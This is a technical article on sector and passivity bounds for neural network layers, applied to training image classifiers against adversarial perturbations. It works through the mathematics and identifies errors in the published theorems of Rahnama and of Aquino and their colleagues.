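# Sector bounds on the layers of a deep network and their use in training against adversarial perturbations

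## What does it mean to put a sector bound on a layer?

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry and passes each result through a fixed curve called the activation function. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixels and the last holds a score for each class. A sector bound on a layer, or on a chain of layers, requires that when the input changes, the output changes by roughly a fixed multiple of that change. The bound also sets how far the output's change may deviate from that multiple.

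Control theory, the engineering study of keeping systems steady under disturbance, has used bounds of this kind since the 1960s, but their use on neural networks is much more recent. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) proposed training image classifiers so that every layer obeys one. *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity* (Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues, 2022) reworked the mathematics. Both methods are meant to protect networks against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input computed to make the network err.

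### Gain

An adversarial perturbation can be too faint to see and still change the predicted class. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace an early explanation to Christian Szegedy and his co-authors, who treated the network as a series of operators. Each operator passes on the perturbation it receives and may enlarge it, and the upper bounds that Szegedy's group could compute on this enlargement were very large. If each of ten layers doubles the length of the perturbation, one that starts with length 0.01 leaves the tenth layer with a length of about 10.

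For two different inputs to a layer, the input change Δu is the difference between them, and the output change Δy is the difference between their outputs. The layer's gain, also called its Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio ‖Δy‖/‖Δu‖ over all such pairs, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a linear layer, the gain equals the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, although it stretches most vectors by less. Most activation functions don't increase the gain. ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, has gain 1.

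Rahnama and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which improves a perturbation step by step, to attack an undefended three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Perturbations of length 0.1 moved the output by 1.233 on average, and perturbations of length 0.3 moved it by 3.641. The ratio of output change to perturbation length is about twelve in both cases, so the network's gain is at least twelve.

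### The sector and its two forms

A sector bound restricts both the length and the direction of Δy, while a limit on gain restricts only its length. This is easiest to draw for a layer with one number in and one number out. On a plot with Δu on the horizontal axis and Δy on the vertical axis, every pair of inputs gives one point. The layer lies in the sector [a, b] if every point falls between a lower line of slope a and an upper line of slope b, both through the origin, in the two opposite wedges that meet there. ReLU lies in [0, 1] because its output never moves in the opposite direction to its input or further than its input. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, lies in [0.1, 1].

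With longer lists of numbers the wedge becomes a cone. Mark the two points aΔu and bΔu, and draw the ball that has the segment between them as its diameter. The output change must land in that ball, whose centre is cΔu with c = (a+b)/2 and whose radius is r‖Δu‖ with r = (b−a)/2:

‖Δy − cΔu‖ ≤ r‖Δu‖, for every pair of inputs.

The condition is incremental because it must hold for every pair of inputs, so it constrains differences between two inputs and not a single input measured from zero. The matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other lies in the sector [0.5, 3]. A quarter turn of the plane has gain 1 but does not lie in [0, 1]. Its output change is as long as the input change but perpendicular to it, which puts it about 1.12‖Δu‖ from the centre of the ball of allowed output changes, whose radius is 0.5‖Δu‖.

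A multiple of Δu can be subtracted from Δy only if the two have the same number of entries, which is seldom true of a classifier's layers. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019) padded the smaller side with zeros in an earlier workshop paper, *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*.

The papers on neural networks mostly write the sector in another way, and the step from one form to the other is short. Square both sides of the inequality and expand:

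‖Δy‖² − (a+b) ΔuᵀΔy + c²‖Δu‖² ≤ r²‖Δu‖².

Here ΔuᵀΔy is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is positive when the two changes point broadly the same way. Since c² − r² = ab, the inequality becomes

‖Δy‖² − (a+b) ΔuᵀΔy + ab‖Δu‖² ≤ 0.

If a+b is positive, dividing by it and reversing the signs gives

ΔuᵀΔy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² ≥ 0, with δ = 1/(a+b) and ν = ab/(a+b).

Control theorists call δ and ν passivity indices, but "sector indices" describes them better here. Rahnama and colleagues also divide by a+b, but they don't state that it must be positive. Dividing by a negative a+b would reverse the inequality, and dividing by zero is undefined.

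The two indices cannot be chosen independently, because their product, δν = ab/(a+b)², is at most 1/4. This follows from (a+b)² − 4ab = (b−a)², which is never negative. The product equals 1/4 only when a = b, in which case the cone is a line and the layer can only multiply changes in its input by a single number.

Going back from the indices to the slopes takes a quadratic equation. The slopes add up to 1/δ and multiply to ν/δ, so they are the two solutions of δs² − s + ν = 0:

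a, b = (1 ∓ √(1 − 4δν)) / (2δ).

These are the slopes that Aquino and colleagues use in their definition of a sector-bounded system.

### The upper slope as a limit on gain

A vector in the ball is no longer than the distance from the origin to the centre plus the radius, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ (|c| + r)‖Δu‖. When a + b is positive, c is also positive and c + r = b. The upper slope b is therefore an upper bound on the gain, and it is the smallest bound that holds for the whole sector, because the sector includes the map that multiplies every input by b.

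Rahnama and colleagues give a different upper bound on the gain, 1/δ whenever δ is positive. This is their first theorem, which they take from Hassan Khalil's textbook on nonlinear systems. It is correct for ν ≥ 0, since dropping the ν term and applying ΔuᵀΔy ≤ ‖Δu‖‖Δy‖ leaves δ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δu‖. The bound is somewhat loose, because 1/δ equals a+b, which exceeds b by the lower slope a.

The theorem as stated fails for negative ν, which the paper explicitly allows for individual layers. For example, the sector [−1, 1.01] has δ = 100 and ν = −101. The map that multiplies every number by 1.01 satisfies the inequality, because for an input change of 1 the three terms are 1.01 − 102.01 + 101 = 0. Its gain is 1.01, but the theorem would give 0.01.

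| Sector | δ | ν | Upper slope b | 1/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1], ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [0.1, 1], leaky ReLU | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 | 1.1 |
| [0.5, 3], the matrix above | 0.29 | 0.43 | 3 | 3.5 |
| [0.53, 0.59] | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| [−1, 1.01] | 100 | −101 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The fourth row comes from the experiments of Rahnama and colleagues, who assign one pair of indices to each network they train as a whole. One of their digit classifiers has δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, with a product of 0.2492, just below the limit of 1/4. The square root in the slope formula is then √0.0032 ≈ 0.057, and the slopes are 0.943/1.78 ≈ 0.53 and 1.057/1.78 ≈ 0.59.

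That is a very narrow cone. Its centre line has slope 0.56 and its radius is 0.03, so the output change must be within about 6 per cent of 0.56 times the input change, and its direction can differ from that of the input change by only about three degrees. A map inside this sector therefore does little except shrink its input. Rounding in the published indices matters this close to the limit (0.885 and 0.275 would give slopes of 0.47 and 0.66), but the cone would still be narrow.

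It is hard to see how a classifier could work with a lower slope of 0.53. Two handwritten sevens that differ in many pixels should receive nearly the same scores, but this slope forces their outputs to stay more than half as far apart as the images. In the paper's measurements, adversarial perturbations of length 0.1 moved the output of the network with this label by 0.244 on average. That ratio of 2.4 is about four times the upper slope, so the trained network does not lie in the sector that the indices define.

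### Where an ordinary Lipschitz bound fits

A limit L on the gain is also a sector, with a = −L and b = L. The ball is then centred at the origin with radius L‖Δu‖, so the condition becomes ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δu‖. The output change can point in any direction, including opposite to the input change.

This sector has no sector indices, however, because its slopes add up to zero and δ = 1/(a+b) would have to be infinite. The last row of the table shows the approach to this limit. As the slopes come closer to symmetry, δ grows without bound and ν falls without bound, while their ratio ν/δ = ab approaches −L². Finite values of δ and ν therefore can't give the ordinary Lipschitz bound exactly, but they can come as close to it as desired.

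Aquino and colleagues present the Lipschitz condition as a special case of their framework. Whether it is depends on which version of the framework one has in mind. Their general condition weighs three terms by matrices Q, S and R:

ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu ≥ 0.

With Q = −I, S = 0 and R = L²I, where I is the identity matrix, the sector bound is exactly the Lipschitz bound. But their theorems on whole networks and on training fix S at ½I, which gives the form with δ and ν and excludes the Lipschitz bound.

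### From feedback loops to layers

The cone goes back to George Zames, an engineer at MIT who wanted to predict whether a feedback loop would stay bounded without solving its equations. In a loop, the output of one component returns as the input of another, so a disturbance can grow each time around. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, introduced gain, conicity and positivity as rough descriptions of a component. He proved that a loop stays bounded if the gain around it is less than one, or if it splits into two suitably proportioned conic parts. He also proved parallel results for continuity, which involves comparing nearby inputs.

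In the second part, Zames (1966) defined a nonlinear element N as inside the sector {α, β} when the inner product of Nx − αx and Nx − βx is never positive. He noted that for an element without memory, this just means that its graph lies in a sector of the plane. Falb, Freedman and Zames, in *Input-Output Stability*, used the same inequality for maps that act on vectors. Replacing x with Δu and Nx with Δy and multiplying out gives the inequality from above, ‖Δy‖² − (a+b) ΔuᵀΔy + ab‖Δu‖² ≤ 0. This replacement matters for adversarial perturbations because the two earlier definitions measure one input from zero, whereas an attacker compares two inputs that are both far from zero.

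The word "passivity" has a separate origin in electrical circuits. Voltage times current is the power a component absorbs, and a passive component never returns more energy than it has taken in. *Input–Output Stability*, a handbook chapter by Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), also represents passivity as a region. The points (u, y) must stay in the quadrants where input and output have the same sign. Stricter versions keep the points away from one or both axes, and when straight lines separate them from both, the region is a cone bounded by two lines of positive slope. Dissipativity theory replaces electrical power with any chosen function of input and output, called the supply rate. The expression ΔuᵀΔy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² is one such supply rate and does not involve physical energy.

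Zames's way of describing components also applies to a neural network, but his theorems about loops do not carry over in the same way, because a classifier of the kind that Rahnama and colleagues studied passes an image through its layers once, without feeding any output back to the input. The question is therefore how much the layers together enlarge a disturbance in a single pass.

### What "Lyapunov" refers to

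Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff call their method Lyapunov-based, which can mislead because Lyapunov stability applies only to systems with a state that changes over time, such as a pendulum. In Lyapunov's theory, from the late nineteenth century, if some energy-like function of the state never increases as the system runs, a state that starts near its resting point stays near it. Takaba and Willems connect this to dissipativity, stating in general terms that the interconnection of dissipative systems is Lyapunov stable under suitable assumptions.

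Rahnama and colleagues treat training as the passage of time. A layer's weights and constants are the state, and the training updates are the law by which the state changes. They then drop this law and keep only the map from the layer's input to its output, with the current weights held fixed. Every condition they impose compares two outputs of this fixed map. None refers to how the weights change during training, so the conditions cannot show that training settles down, and after training the state no longer changes. The workshop paper also gives each layer a stored energy with a rate of change, but it sets that rate equal to the supply rate, and its final bound again contains only input and output changes.

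Some other defences do involve real dynamics. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a network in which one part is a differential equation that runs while the network classifies an input. The equation's resting points are designed to be Lyapunov-stable, which is meant to make a slightly perturbed input settle where the clean one would have. A sector bound is a statement about a function and involves no such settling, and "Lyapunov" can be replaced with "input-output" throughout the work of Rahnama and his co-authors without losing any of the mathematics.

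### Is the condition more general than Lipschitz continuity?

Rahnama and colleagues define a stable and robust system as one where, for any two inputs, a positive γ exists with ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δu‖. They call this "more general than enforcing Lipschitz continuity" because the relation need hold only locally, places no constraint on initial conditions, and allows maps that are discontinuous or not differentiable.

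The definition's meaning depends on whether γ may vary with the pair of inputs. If one γ must serve for all pairs, the definition is exactly the Lipschitz condition, as Brau and colleagues and textbooks state it. A jump is then impossible, since inputs closer together than τ/γ give outputs closer together than τ. If each pair may have its own γ, the definition excludes no function, because the ratio of output change to input change is finite for any two different inputs. A step from 0 to 1 would then count as robust, even though two inputs on either side of the step can be arbitrarily close.

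The other reasons don't support the remark either. A layer that satisfies the relation only in a region is still Lipschitz continuous on that region. A fixed layer has no initial conditions. Lipschitz continuity doesn't require differentiability, since ReLU is Lipschitz continuous but not differentiable at zero.

The remark is easier to defend for the sector condition than for this definition. With δ = 0 and ν = 0, the inequality reduces to ΔuᵀΔy ≥ 0. A step function from 0 to 1 satisfies this because its output never falls as its input rises, but it is not Lipschitz. The inequality also excludes some Lipschitz maps, such as the one that reverses the sign of every number, so neither class contains the other. With these indices the inequality does not limit gain, so it cannot protect against an attacker on its own, and the conditions that Rahnama and colleagues place on each layer's weights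 therefore require δ to be positive. When δ is positive, every map in the sector has a gain of at most b and is therefore Lipschitz. Conversely, any map with gain L lies in [−L, L] and in every wider sector, so the sectors together admit exactly the Lipschitz maps. Aquino and colleagues make the more modest and correct claim that a sector lets the designer choose two slopes independently, whereas a Lipschitz bound allows only one symmetric pair. This lets the designer describe a layer more precisely, but the layers that qualify are Lipschitz either way.

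## When does a single layer stay inside a given sector?

A layer computes y = φ(Wu + h), with input u, weight matrix W, constants h and activation function φ. Whether the layer lies in a sector [a, b] depends on W and on how steep φ can be, but not on h, which cancels in the difference between two inputs to φ. Xu and Sivaranjani (2023) use this in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*. They adjust a trained network's weights until the network satisfies a chosen dissipativity inequality, then recover accuracy by retraining only the constants, which cannot break the inequality.

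### The inequality for one neuron

Each entry of the output belongs to one neuron. Let v = Wu + h be the input to φ, so that Δv = WΔu. The function φ is slope-restricted in [α, β] if the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between α and β. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are slope-restricted in [0, 1], and leaky ReLU is slope-restricted in [c, 1], where c is the factor by which it multiplies negative numbers.

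Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this restriction into a quadratic inequality. For neuron j, the ratio Δyⱼ/Δvⱼ lies between α and β, so subtracting α from it leaves a number that is at least zero, and subtracting β leaves one that is at most zero. The product of the two is therefore never positive. Multiplying by Δvⱼ² removes the fractions:

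(Δyⱼ − αΔvⱼ)(Δyⱼ − βΔvⱼ) ≤ 0.

With the abbreviations m = (α+β)/2 and p = αβ, which Aquino and colleagues use, this expands to

Δyⱼ² − 2mΔvⱼΔyⱼ + pΔvⱼ² ≤ 0.

This is the scalar form of the sector inequality, with α and β as the slopes. For ReLU, m = ½ and p = 0, so it becomes Δyⱼ² ≤ ΔvⱼΔyⱼ.

### From neurons to the layer

The weight matrix mixes the entries of Δu before they reach the neurons, so a layer whose neurons all lie in [0, 1] need not lie in [0, 1] itself. To get from one to the other, multiply the inequality for neuron j by a number λⱼ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and add up the results. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. With Δv replaced by WΔu, the sum is

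N = ΔyᵀΛΔy − 2mΔuᵀWᵀΛΔy + pΔuᵀWᵀΛWΔu ≤ 0.

The sector asks for something else, namely that

s = ΔuᵀΔy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖²

is never negative. Suppose that some choice of multipliers makes s + N ≥ 0 for all vectors Δu and Δy, including pairs that the layer could never produce. For the pairs that it does produce, N is at most zero, so s ≥ −N ≥ 0 and the layer lies in the sector. Control theorists call this way of using one quadratic inequality to prove another the S-procedure.

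The sum s + N is a quadratic expression in the entries of Δy and Δu, and it is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Written in blocks, with a semicolon between the rows, the condition is

M = [ Λ − δI, ½I − mΛW ; ½I − mWᵀΛ, pWᵀΛW − νI ] ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means "has no negative eigenvalue". This is Theorem 1 of Aquino and colleagues for the case of a sector. For fixed weights, the unknowns are the multipliers, and M depends on them linearly. Such a condition is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI, and standard software for semidefinite programming can find suitable multipliers or report that none exist. The top-left block already requires every multiplier to be at least δ.

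The LMI can hold for one layer and fail for another with the same spectral norm. With indices δ = 0.5 and ν = −2, the sector's slopes are −1.24 and 3.24. A ReLU layer with W = 3I is in this sector because its output changes by between 0 and 3 times the input change in each coordinate. With every multiplier equal to 0.75, M reduces to copies of the two-by-two matrix [0.25, −0.625 ; −0.625, 2]. Its diagonal entries are positive and its determinant is 0.11, so the LMI holds. For W = −3I, the determinant condition becomes 9λ² − 2λ + 5 ≤ 0, which no λ satisfies. This layer is outside the sector because its output can change by −3 times the input change, which is below the lower slope.

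The theorem also allows other quadratic inequalities, specified by the matrices Q, S and R. If they express a Lipschitz bound L, setting every multiplier of a ReLU layer to 2 reduces the LMI to L ≥ ‖W‖, so the LMI is no more conservative than the spectral-norm bound. A sector [a, b] corresponds to Q = −I, S = ½(a+b)I and R = −abI. Xu and Sivaranjani list S = (a+b)I in their catalogue of properties, which is double the correct value because S enters the inequality twice. Their entry for a cone with a given centre and radius has the right factor.

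### When the LMI fails

If the software finds no multipliers, the layer may still be in the sector. The S-procedure has only the neuron-wise inequalities to work with, and these leave out part of what is true of a ReLU layer. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, report that they first expected the neuron-wise inequalities to generate every quadratic inequality between input and output changes of a ReLU layer. They then found examples where additional inequalities gave tighter Lipschitz bounds. One of the missing inequalities links two neurons:

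(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ 0.

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, so do the output changes Δy₁ and Δy₂, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs differ, Δy₁Δy₂ is no lower than Δv₁Δv₂, and the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². Vahedi Noori and colleagues also describe the complete set, but testing membership means checking 4ⁿ conditions for n neurons. A layer of 50 neurons would need about 10³⁰, so in practice one adds a few inequalities and accepts some slack.

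Fazlyab and colleagues had already tried to link neurons by applying the slope restriction to the difference between two neurons as well as to each neuron alone. A small example shows that this step fails. Suppose one ReLU neuron's input goes from 0 to 1, so its output rises by 1, while another's input goes from −1 to 0, so its output stays at 0. Both inputs change by 1, and the linking term in their Lemma 1 is 2(1−1)(1−0) − 2(1−0)² = −2, but the lemma requires it to be non-negative. The slope restriction covers two points on one curve, whereas the lemma applies it to two changes that can have different starting points. Aquino and colleagues use only a diagonal Λ, so the failure doesn't affect their theorem.

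### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over an image and records a weighted sum at every position. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it. Aquino and colleagues write the image as a vector and the filter as a grid of the same size as the image. Each row of the filter gives a circulant matrix, in which every row is the previous one shifted by one place. These matrices form the first row of blocks in a larger matrix C, and each later row of blocks is the previous one shifted by one block. The output vector is C times the input vector, and the LMI holds with C in place of W.

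With several channels, such as the three colours of an image, Rahnama and colleagues build one such matrix for each pair of input and output channels and arrange the matrices in a grid. They describe the result as valid for any padding and stride, but a circulant matrix represents a filter that moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges. Zero padding or a larger stride gives a different matrix, though the LMI applies to it equally well.

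The greater difficulty is the size of the matrices. A layer that turns a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels into 64 feature maps of the same size has a weight matrix with 65,536 rows and 3,072 columns, and M has 68,608 rows. Aquino and colleagues judge that solving an LMI for each layer would make training much slower, so they look for a condition on the spectral norm alone, as Rahnama and colleagues did before them.

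### Layers that cannot have a positive lower slope

Some layers cannot satisfy certain sector bounds, whatever the training method. If δ and ν are both positive, the lower slope a is also positive, and every input change must produce an output change at least a times as long. A layer fails this requirement if W has a null space, meaning that Wz = 0 for some nonzero z. Moving the input by z leaves v, and therefore the output, unchanged. With Δu = z and Δy = 0, the sector expression s equals −ν‖z‖², which is negative for every positive ν.

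Every matrix with more columns than rows has a nontrivial null space, so some changes to the input of a layer that reduces dimension leave its output unchanged. Such a layer cannot have ν above zero, whatever its weights and activation function. Padding the output with zeros to match the input's length doesn't help, since the change in output is still zero. A layer that keeps the dimension can have the same problem. For example, a convolution with wrap-around edges whose filter weights add up to zero, as in an edge detector, gives the same output when every pixel brightens by the same amount.

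A classifier has to reduce dimension somewhere. The digit classifier of Rahnama and colleagues takes images of 784 pixels through layers of 50, 20 and 10 neurons, and in one version they assign the three layers ν = 0.29, 0.27 and 0.27. The first weight matrix has 784 columns and 50 rows, so its null space has at least 734 dimensions. No choice of weights gives any of the three layers its assigned indices. Yet Rahnama and colleagues recommend positive values of both indices for every layer as best practice.

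Rahnama and colleagues also argue that pooling layers preserve the sector, because taking the maximum or average of a block of pixels shortens the change in the output. This shortening can't push a layer above the upper slope, but it can push it below a positive lower slope. For example, under max pooling, changing a pixel that isn't the largest in its block may have no effect on the output.

For ReLU, ν cannot be positive even if W is square and invertible. Some input then makes every entry of v equal to −1, so all neurons are off. A small change to this input leaves the output at zero, and s is again −ν‖Δu‖². The same obstruction appears in the lower-right block of the LMI, which is −νI for ReLU because p is zero.

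Leaky ReLU only partly escapes this. Suppose W is square and invertible and the leak is α. A small input change Δu changes the output by WΔu when every neuron is on, and by αWΔu when every neuron is off. If the layer is in a sector with lower slope a > 0 and upper slope b, the shorter of these output changes must be at least a‖Δu‖ and the longer at most b‖Δu‖, so a ≤ αb. For the sector indices, this means δν can be at most α/(1+α)², which is 0.083 for a leak of 0.1. (The same limit applies to a layer with more outputs than inputs, by the same argument applied to the outputs that the inner product pairs with an input.) The layers in the digit classifier have values of δν of about 0.25. Even if a layer didn't reduce the dimension, indices of δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27 would require a leak of at least 0.71, and an activation function with that leak is close to a straight line.

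### The spectral-norm limit of Rahnama and colleagues

Theorem 3 of Rahnama and colleagues states that a layer has the sector property with indices δ > 0 and ν if

‖W‖ ≤ 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ.

For δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27, the limit is 1.23 + 0.60 = 1.83. The null-space argument shows that a norm below this limit is not always enough to keep a layer in the sector. For example, the zero matrix has norm 0, but its s is −0.27‖Δu‖².

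The error lies in the direction of the proof. To prove membership of the sector, one must show that s is at least zero, for example by finding a smaller quantity that is at least zero. The proof finds a larger one instead. For any two vectors,

ΔuᵀΔy ≤ ‖Δu‖²/(2δ) + (δ/2)‖Δy‖²,

because the right side minus the left is ‖Δu − δΔy‖²/(2δ). Putting this into s gives

s ≤ (1/(2δ) − ν)‖Δu‖² − (δ/2)‖Δy‖².

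The paper writes |ν| where −ν belongs, and then asks for the right side to be non-negative. But s can be negative while something larger than s is positive. What does follow is the converse. If the layer is in the sector, then s ≥ 0, the right side is also at least zero, and

‖Δy‖² ≤ (1/δ² − 2ν/δ)‖Δu‖².

The calculation gives a limit on gain that every layer in the sector satisfies. This is therefore a necessary condition for a layer to be in the sector, but it appears in the theorem as a sufficient one.

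The weight matrix W = −I, which has norm 1, gives a counterexample that doesn't require ν to be positive. Suppose one input coordinate of a ReLU layer with these weights and no bias changes from −1 to −2 while the others stay fixed. The corresponding output goes from 1 to 2, so the input change is −1 and the output change is +1. With δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27, the sector expression is −1 − 0.90 − 0.27 = −2.17. With ν = 0, it is still −1.90. Leaky ReLU gives the same numbers because it also leaves positive values unchanged.

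Three smaller steps fail as well:

- The sign of ν matters. In terms of the slopes, 1/δ² − 2ν/δ equals a² + b², so the corrected limit on gain is √(a²+b²), slightly above the upper slope b. For δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27, it is 0.80, and b is 0.65. With |ν| in place of −ν, the limit moves the wrong way when ν is positive. If δ stays at 0.90 and ν rises from 0 to 0.27, the upper slope falls from 1.11 to 0.65, while the published limit rises from 1.23 to 1.83. The paper remarks on this rise as a feature of the method.
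- The derivation limits the square of the norm. The proof treats ‖W‖² and the spectral norm as nearly equal, which is true only for norms close to 1 or 0. Even with |ν| left in place, the limit on the norm would be √1.83 = 1.35.
- The proof replaces ‖Δy‖² with the larger quantity ‖W‖²‖Δu‖² in a term with a minus sign. This lowers the expression, but the paper writes the inequality as if it raised it.

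None of the three repairs changes the main point, because the corrected inequality is still necessary but not sufficient. The closest thing to a published correction is a letter by Aquino and colleagues, with Rahnama as second author. They note that the earlier paper, which Rahnama and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2020, offered a passivity approach but no certificate. They don't discuss the theorem or its proof.

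### How much a limit on the norm can certify

A limit on ‖W‖ restricts the size of a layer's output change but not its direction. A ReLU or leaky ReLU layer with ‖W‖ = w has a gain of at most w, so it lies in [−w, w]. That interval fits inside [a, b] if a is negative and w is at most |a|. The upper slope b adds no further restriction, because a + b is positive and b is therefore larger than |a|. For these activation functions, |a| is the highest limit on the norm that works, since the layer with W = −wI can change its output by −w times the input change. If a is zero or positive, no useful limit exists.

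Aquino and colleagues derive their limit from the LMI. They give all neurons the same multiplier λ and require the diagonal blocks of M to outweigh the off-diagonal ones, which guarantees that M has no negative eigenvalue. For ReLU this means that ½ + ½λ‖W‖ must be no larger than λ − δ and no larger than −ν. The best choice is λ = δ − ν, and it leads to

‖W‖ ≤ (2|ν| − 1)/(δ + |ν|), for negative ν.

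Unlike the 2019 theorem, this argument proves that any ReLU layer meeting the limit is in the sector. But the limit is low. For δ = 0.5 and ν = −2, it is 3/2.5 = 1.2, so the condition certifies an upper slope of 3.24 only for layers whose norm already bounds their gain by 1.2. W = 3I fails the condition, although it satisfies the LMI.

The same is true of every negative ν. With n = |ν|, the size L = |a| of the lower slope solves δL² + L = n. Substituting Aquino's limit for L makes the left side smaller than n by n(δ − n + 1)²/(δ + n)², which is never negative, so the limit is never above |a|. The norm of any ReLU layer that passes the test is therefore enough to show that the layer lies in the sector, without the LMI, the multipliers or the sector indices.

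| δ, ν | Sector | Limit of Rahnama and colleagues | Limit of Aquino and colleagues, ReLU | Best possible limit on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.27 | [0.46, 0.65] | 1.83 | none | none |
| 0.5, −0.4 | [−0.34, 2.34] | 5.6 | none | 0.34 |
| 0.5, −1.5 | [−1, 3] | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, −2 | [−1.24, 3.24] | 12 | 1.2 | 1.24 |

In the second row, the limit of Aquino and colleagues is negative, so even a layer whose weights are all zero fails the test. This happens for ReLU whenever ν is above −½ (and below δ, as the proof requires). A positive ν therefore makes their condition impossible to satisfy, although Aquino and colleagues say only that it makes the condition harder to satisfy. The threshold is the same for leaky ReLU, because a layer that met both block conditions with ν above −½ would need m² ≤ p, but (α+β)²/4 is always larger than αβ when the two slopes differ.

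The loss comes from the bound on the off-diagonal block, ½I − mλW. The proof bounds the norm of this block by ½ + mλ‖W‖. The norm equals that bound when W is a negative multiple of the identity, so the condition treats every weight matrix as this worst case. It therefore discards the information about direction that a sector adds to a limit on gain.

### Is leaky ReLU more robust?

Both groups argue that their theory favours leaky ReLU over ReLU. Rahnama and colleagues say that their results, together with Lyapunov theory, suggest that leaky ReLU is more robust. But their limit on the norm doesn't depend on the leak. The proof uses only the fact that no slope exceeds 1, and they note that the results also hold for plain ReLU. Their gain bound of 1/δ is slightly higher for leaky ReLU, which favours plain ReLU.

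Aquino and colleagues base their argument on their norm condition, which for a general activation function reads

‖W‖ ≤ (1/m)(1 − (δ + ½)(1 − pσ²)/(δ − ν)),

where σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. They observe that p is zero for ReLU, that this makes the right side smaller, and that leaky ReLU may therefore be more robust. The observation holds if m stays fixed, but the leak also raises m, from 0.5 to 0.55 for a leak of 0.1, and m is in the denominator. With δ = 0.5 and ν = −2, the limit for leaky ReLU is 1.09 if σ is zero, as it is in every layer that reduces dimension. It can reach 1.19 at most, if W stretches all vectors equally. Both values are below the 1.2 for ReLU.

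Other indices don't reverse the order. With k = (δ + ½)/(δ − ν), the limit for ReLU is 2(1 − k). A leaky layer could have a higher limit only if 4k(1 − k) were greater than 1, which is impossible for any k. Under the paper's reading, the condition would favour ReLU, although the difference comes more from slack in the proof than from any property of the layers.

The effect of a leak on the layer depends on W, the weight matrix. Vahedi Noori and colleagues write leaky ReLU as αv + (1 − α)ReLU(v), which splits a leaky layer into a linear part, αWu plus constants, and a scaled ReLU layer. If W is close to a positive multiple of the identity, the linear part raises the lower slope. If W = −I and α = 0.1, it lowers the upper slope instead, and the layer's possible slopes go from [−1, 0] to [−1, −0.1]. The upper limit on the gain stays the same in both cases, since ReLU and leaky ReLU both leave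 positive numbers unchanged. The leak guarantees a minimum response where ReLU would give none, but this does not protect against an attacker looking for the input change with the largest effect.

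## What happens to the bound when layers are stacked?

An attacker changes the first layer's input to alter the last layer's output, so bounds on single layers help only if they combine into a bound on the whole network. Bounds on gain combine by multiplication. If one layer at most doubles the length of a change and the next at most triples it, the two together multiply it by at most six. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the gain of any network whose activation functions have gain 1.

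This bound takes little computation but is often far too high. A network reaches it only if each layer's output change points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, with the relevant neurons switched on. In *LipKernel*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the product loose and note that semidefinite programming gives much tighter bounds. Computing the exact gain is NP-hard, meaning that no known method runs in time polynomial in the size of the network, so it is impractical for large networks. Practical methods therefore compute an upper bound, and they differ in how much information about a change they keep from one layer to the next, with the product keeping only the change's length.

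### Turns add up

A sector restricts direction as well as gain, so stacking sectors could give a tighter bound than stacking gains alone. When each layer has one number in and one number out, and the slopes are positive, a layer in [a₁, b₁] followed by one in [a₂, b₂] gives a network in [a₁a₂, b₁b₂]. This rule fails for layers with vector inputs and outputs, because such a layer can turn a change as well as stretch it.

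A layer that rotates the plane by 50 degrees produces an output change Δy as long as the input change Δu, with inner product ΔuᵀΔy = cos 50° ‖Δu‖² ≈ 0.643‖Δu‖². The layer therefore satisfies the sector inequality whenever δ + ν is at most 0.643. Choosing δ = ν = 0.32 gives a sector with slopes 0.36 and 2.76. Two of these layers in a row rotate the plane by 100 degrees, so the inner product becomes −0.174‖Δu‖². No sector with positive δ and a nonnegative lower slope allows a negative inner product. The one-number rule would have given the two-layer stack a lower slope of 0.13.

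If a layer's sector has a positive lower slope, the largest possible angle between Δu and Δy has cosine 2√(δν). This follows from drawing a line from the origin tangent to the ball of allowed output changes. When layers are stacked, these angles can add up, and once their sum reaches 90 degrees, the layer sectors no longer guarantee a positive lower slope for the network. In two of the digit classifiers of Rahnama and colleagues, the first layer has δ = 0.92 and ν = 0.27, so its slopes lie between 0.50 and 0.59 and its angle is at most 4.6 degrees. If every layer had this limit, the sum would pass 90 degrees at the twentieth layer and the guarantee would end there.

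### The cosine condition of 2019

Turning is central to a theorem in the workshop paper by Rahnama and colleagues, although they don't present it that way. They consider a deliberately weak attacker who can only add the same amount to every entry of the input. On an image, this is a uniform change of brightness.

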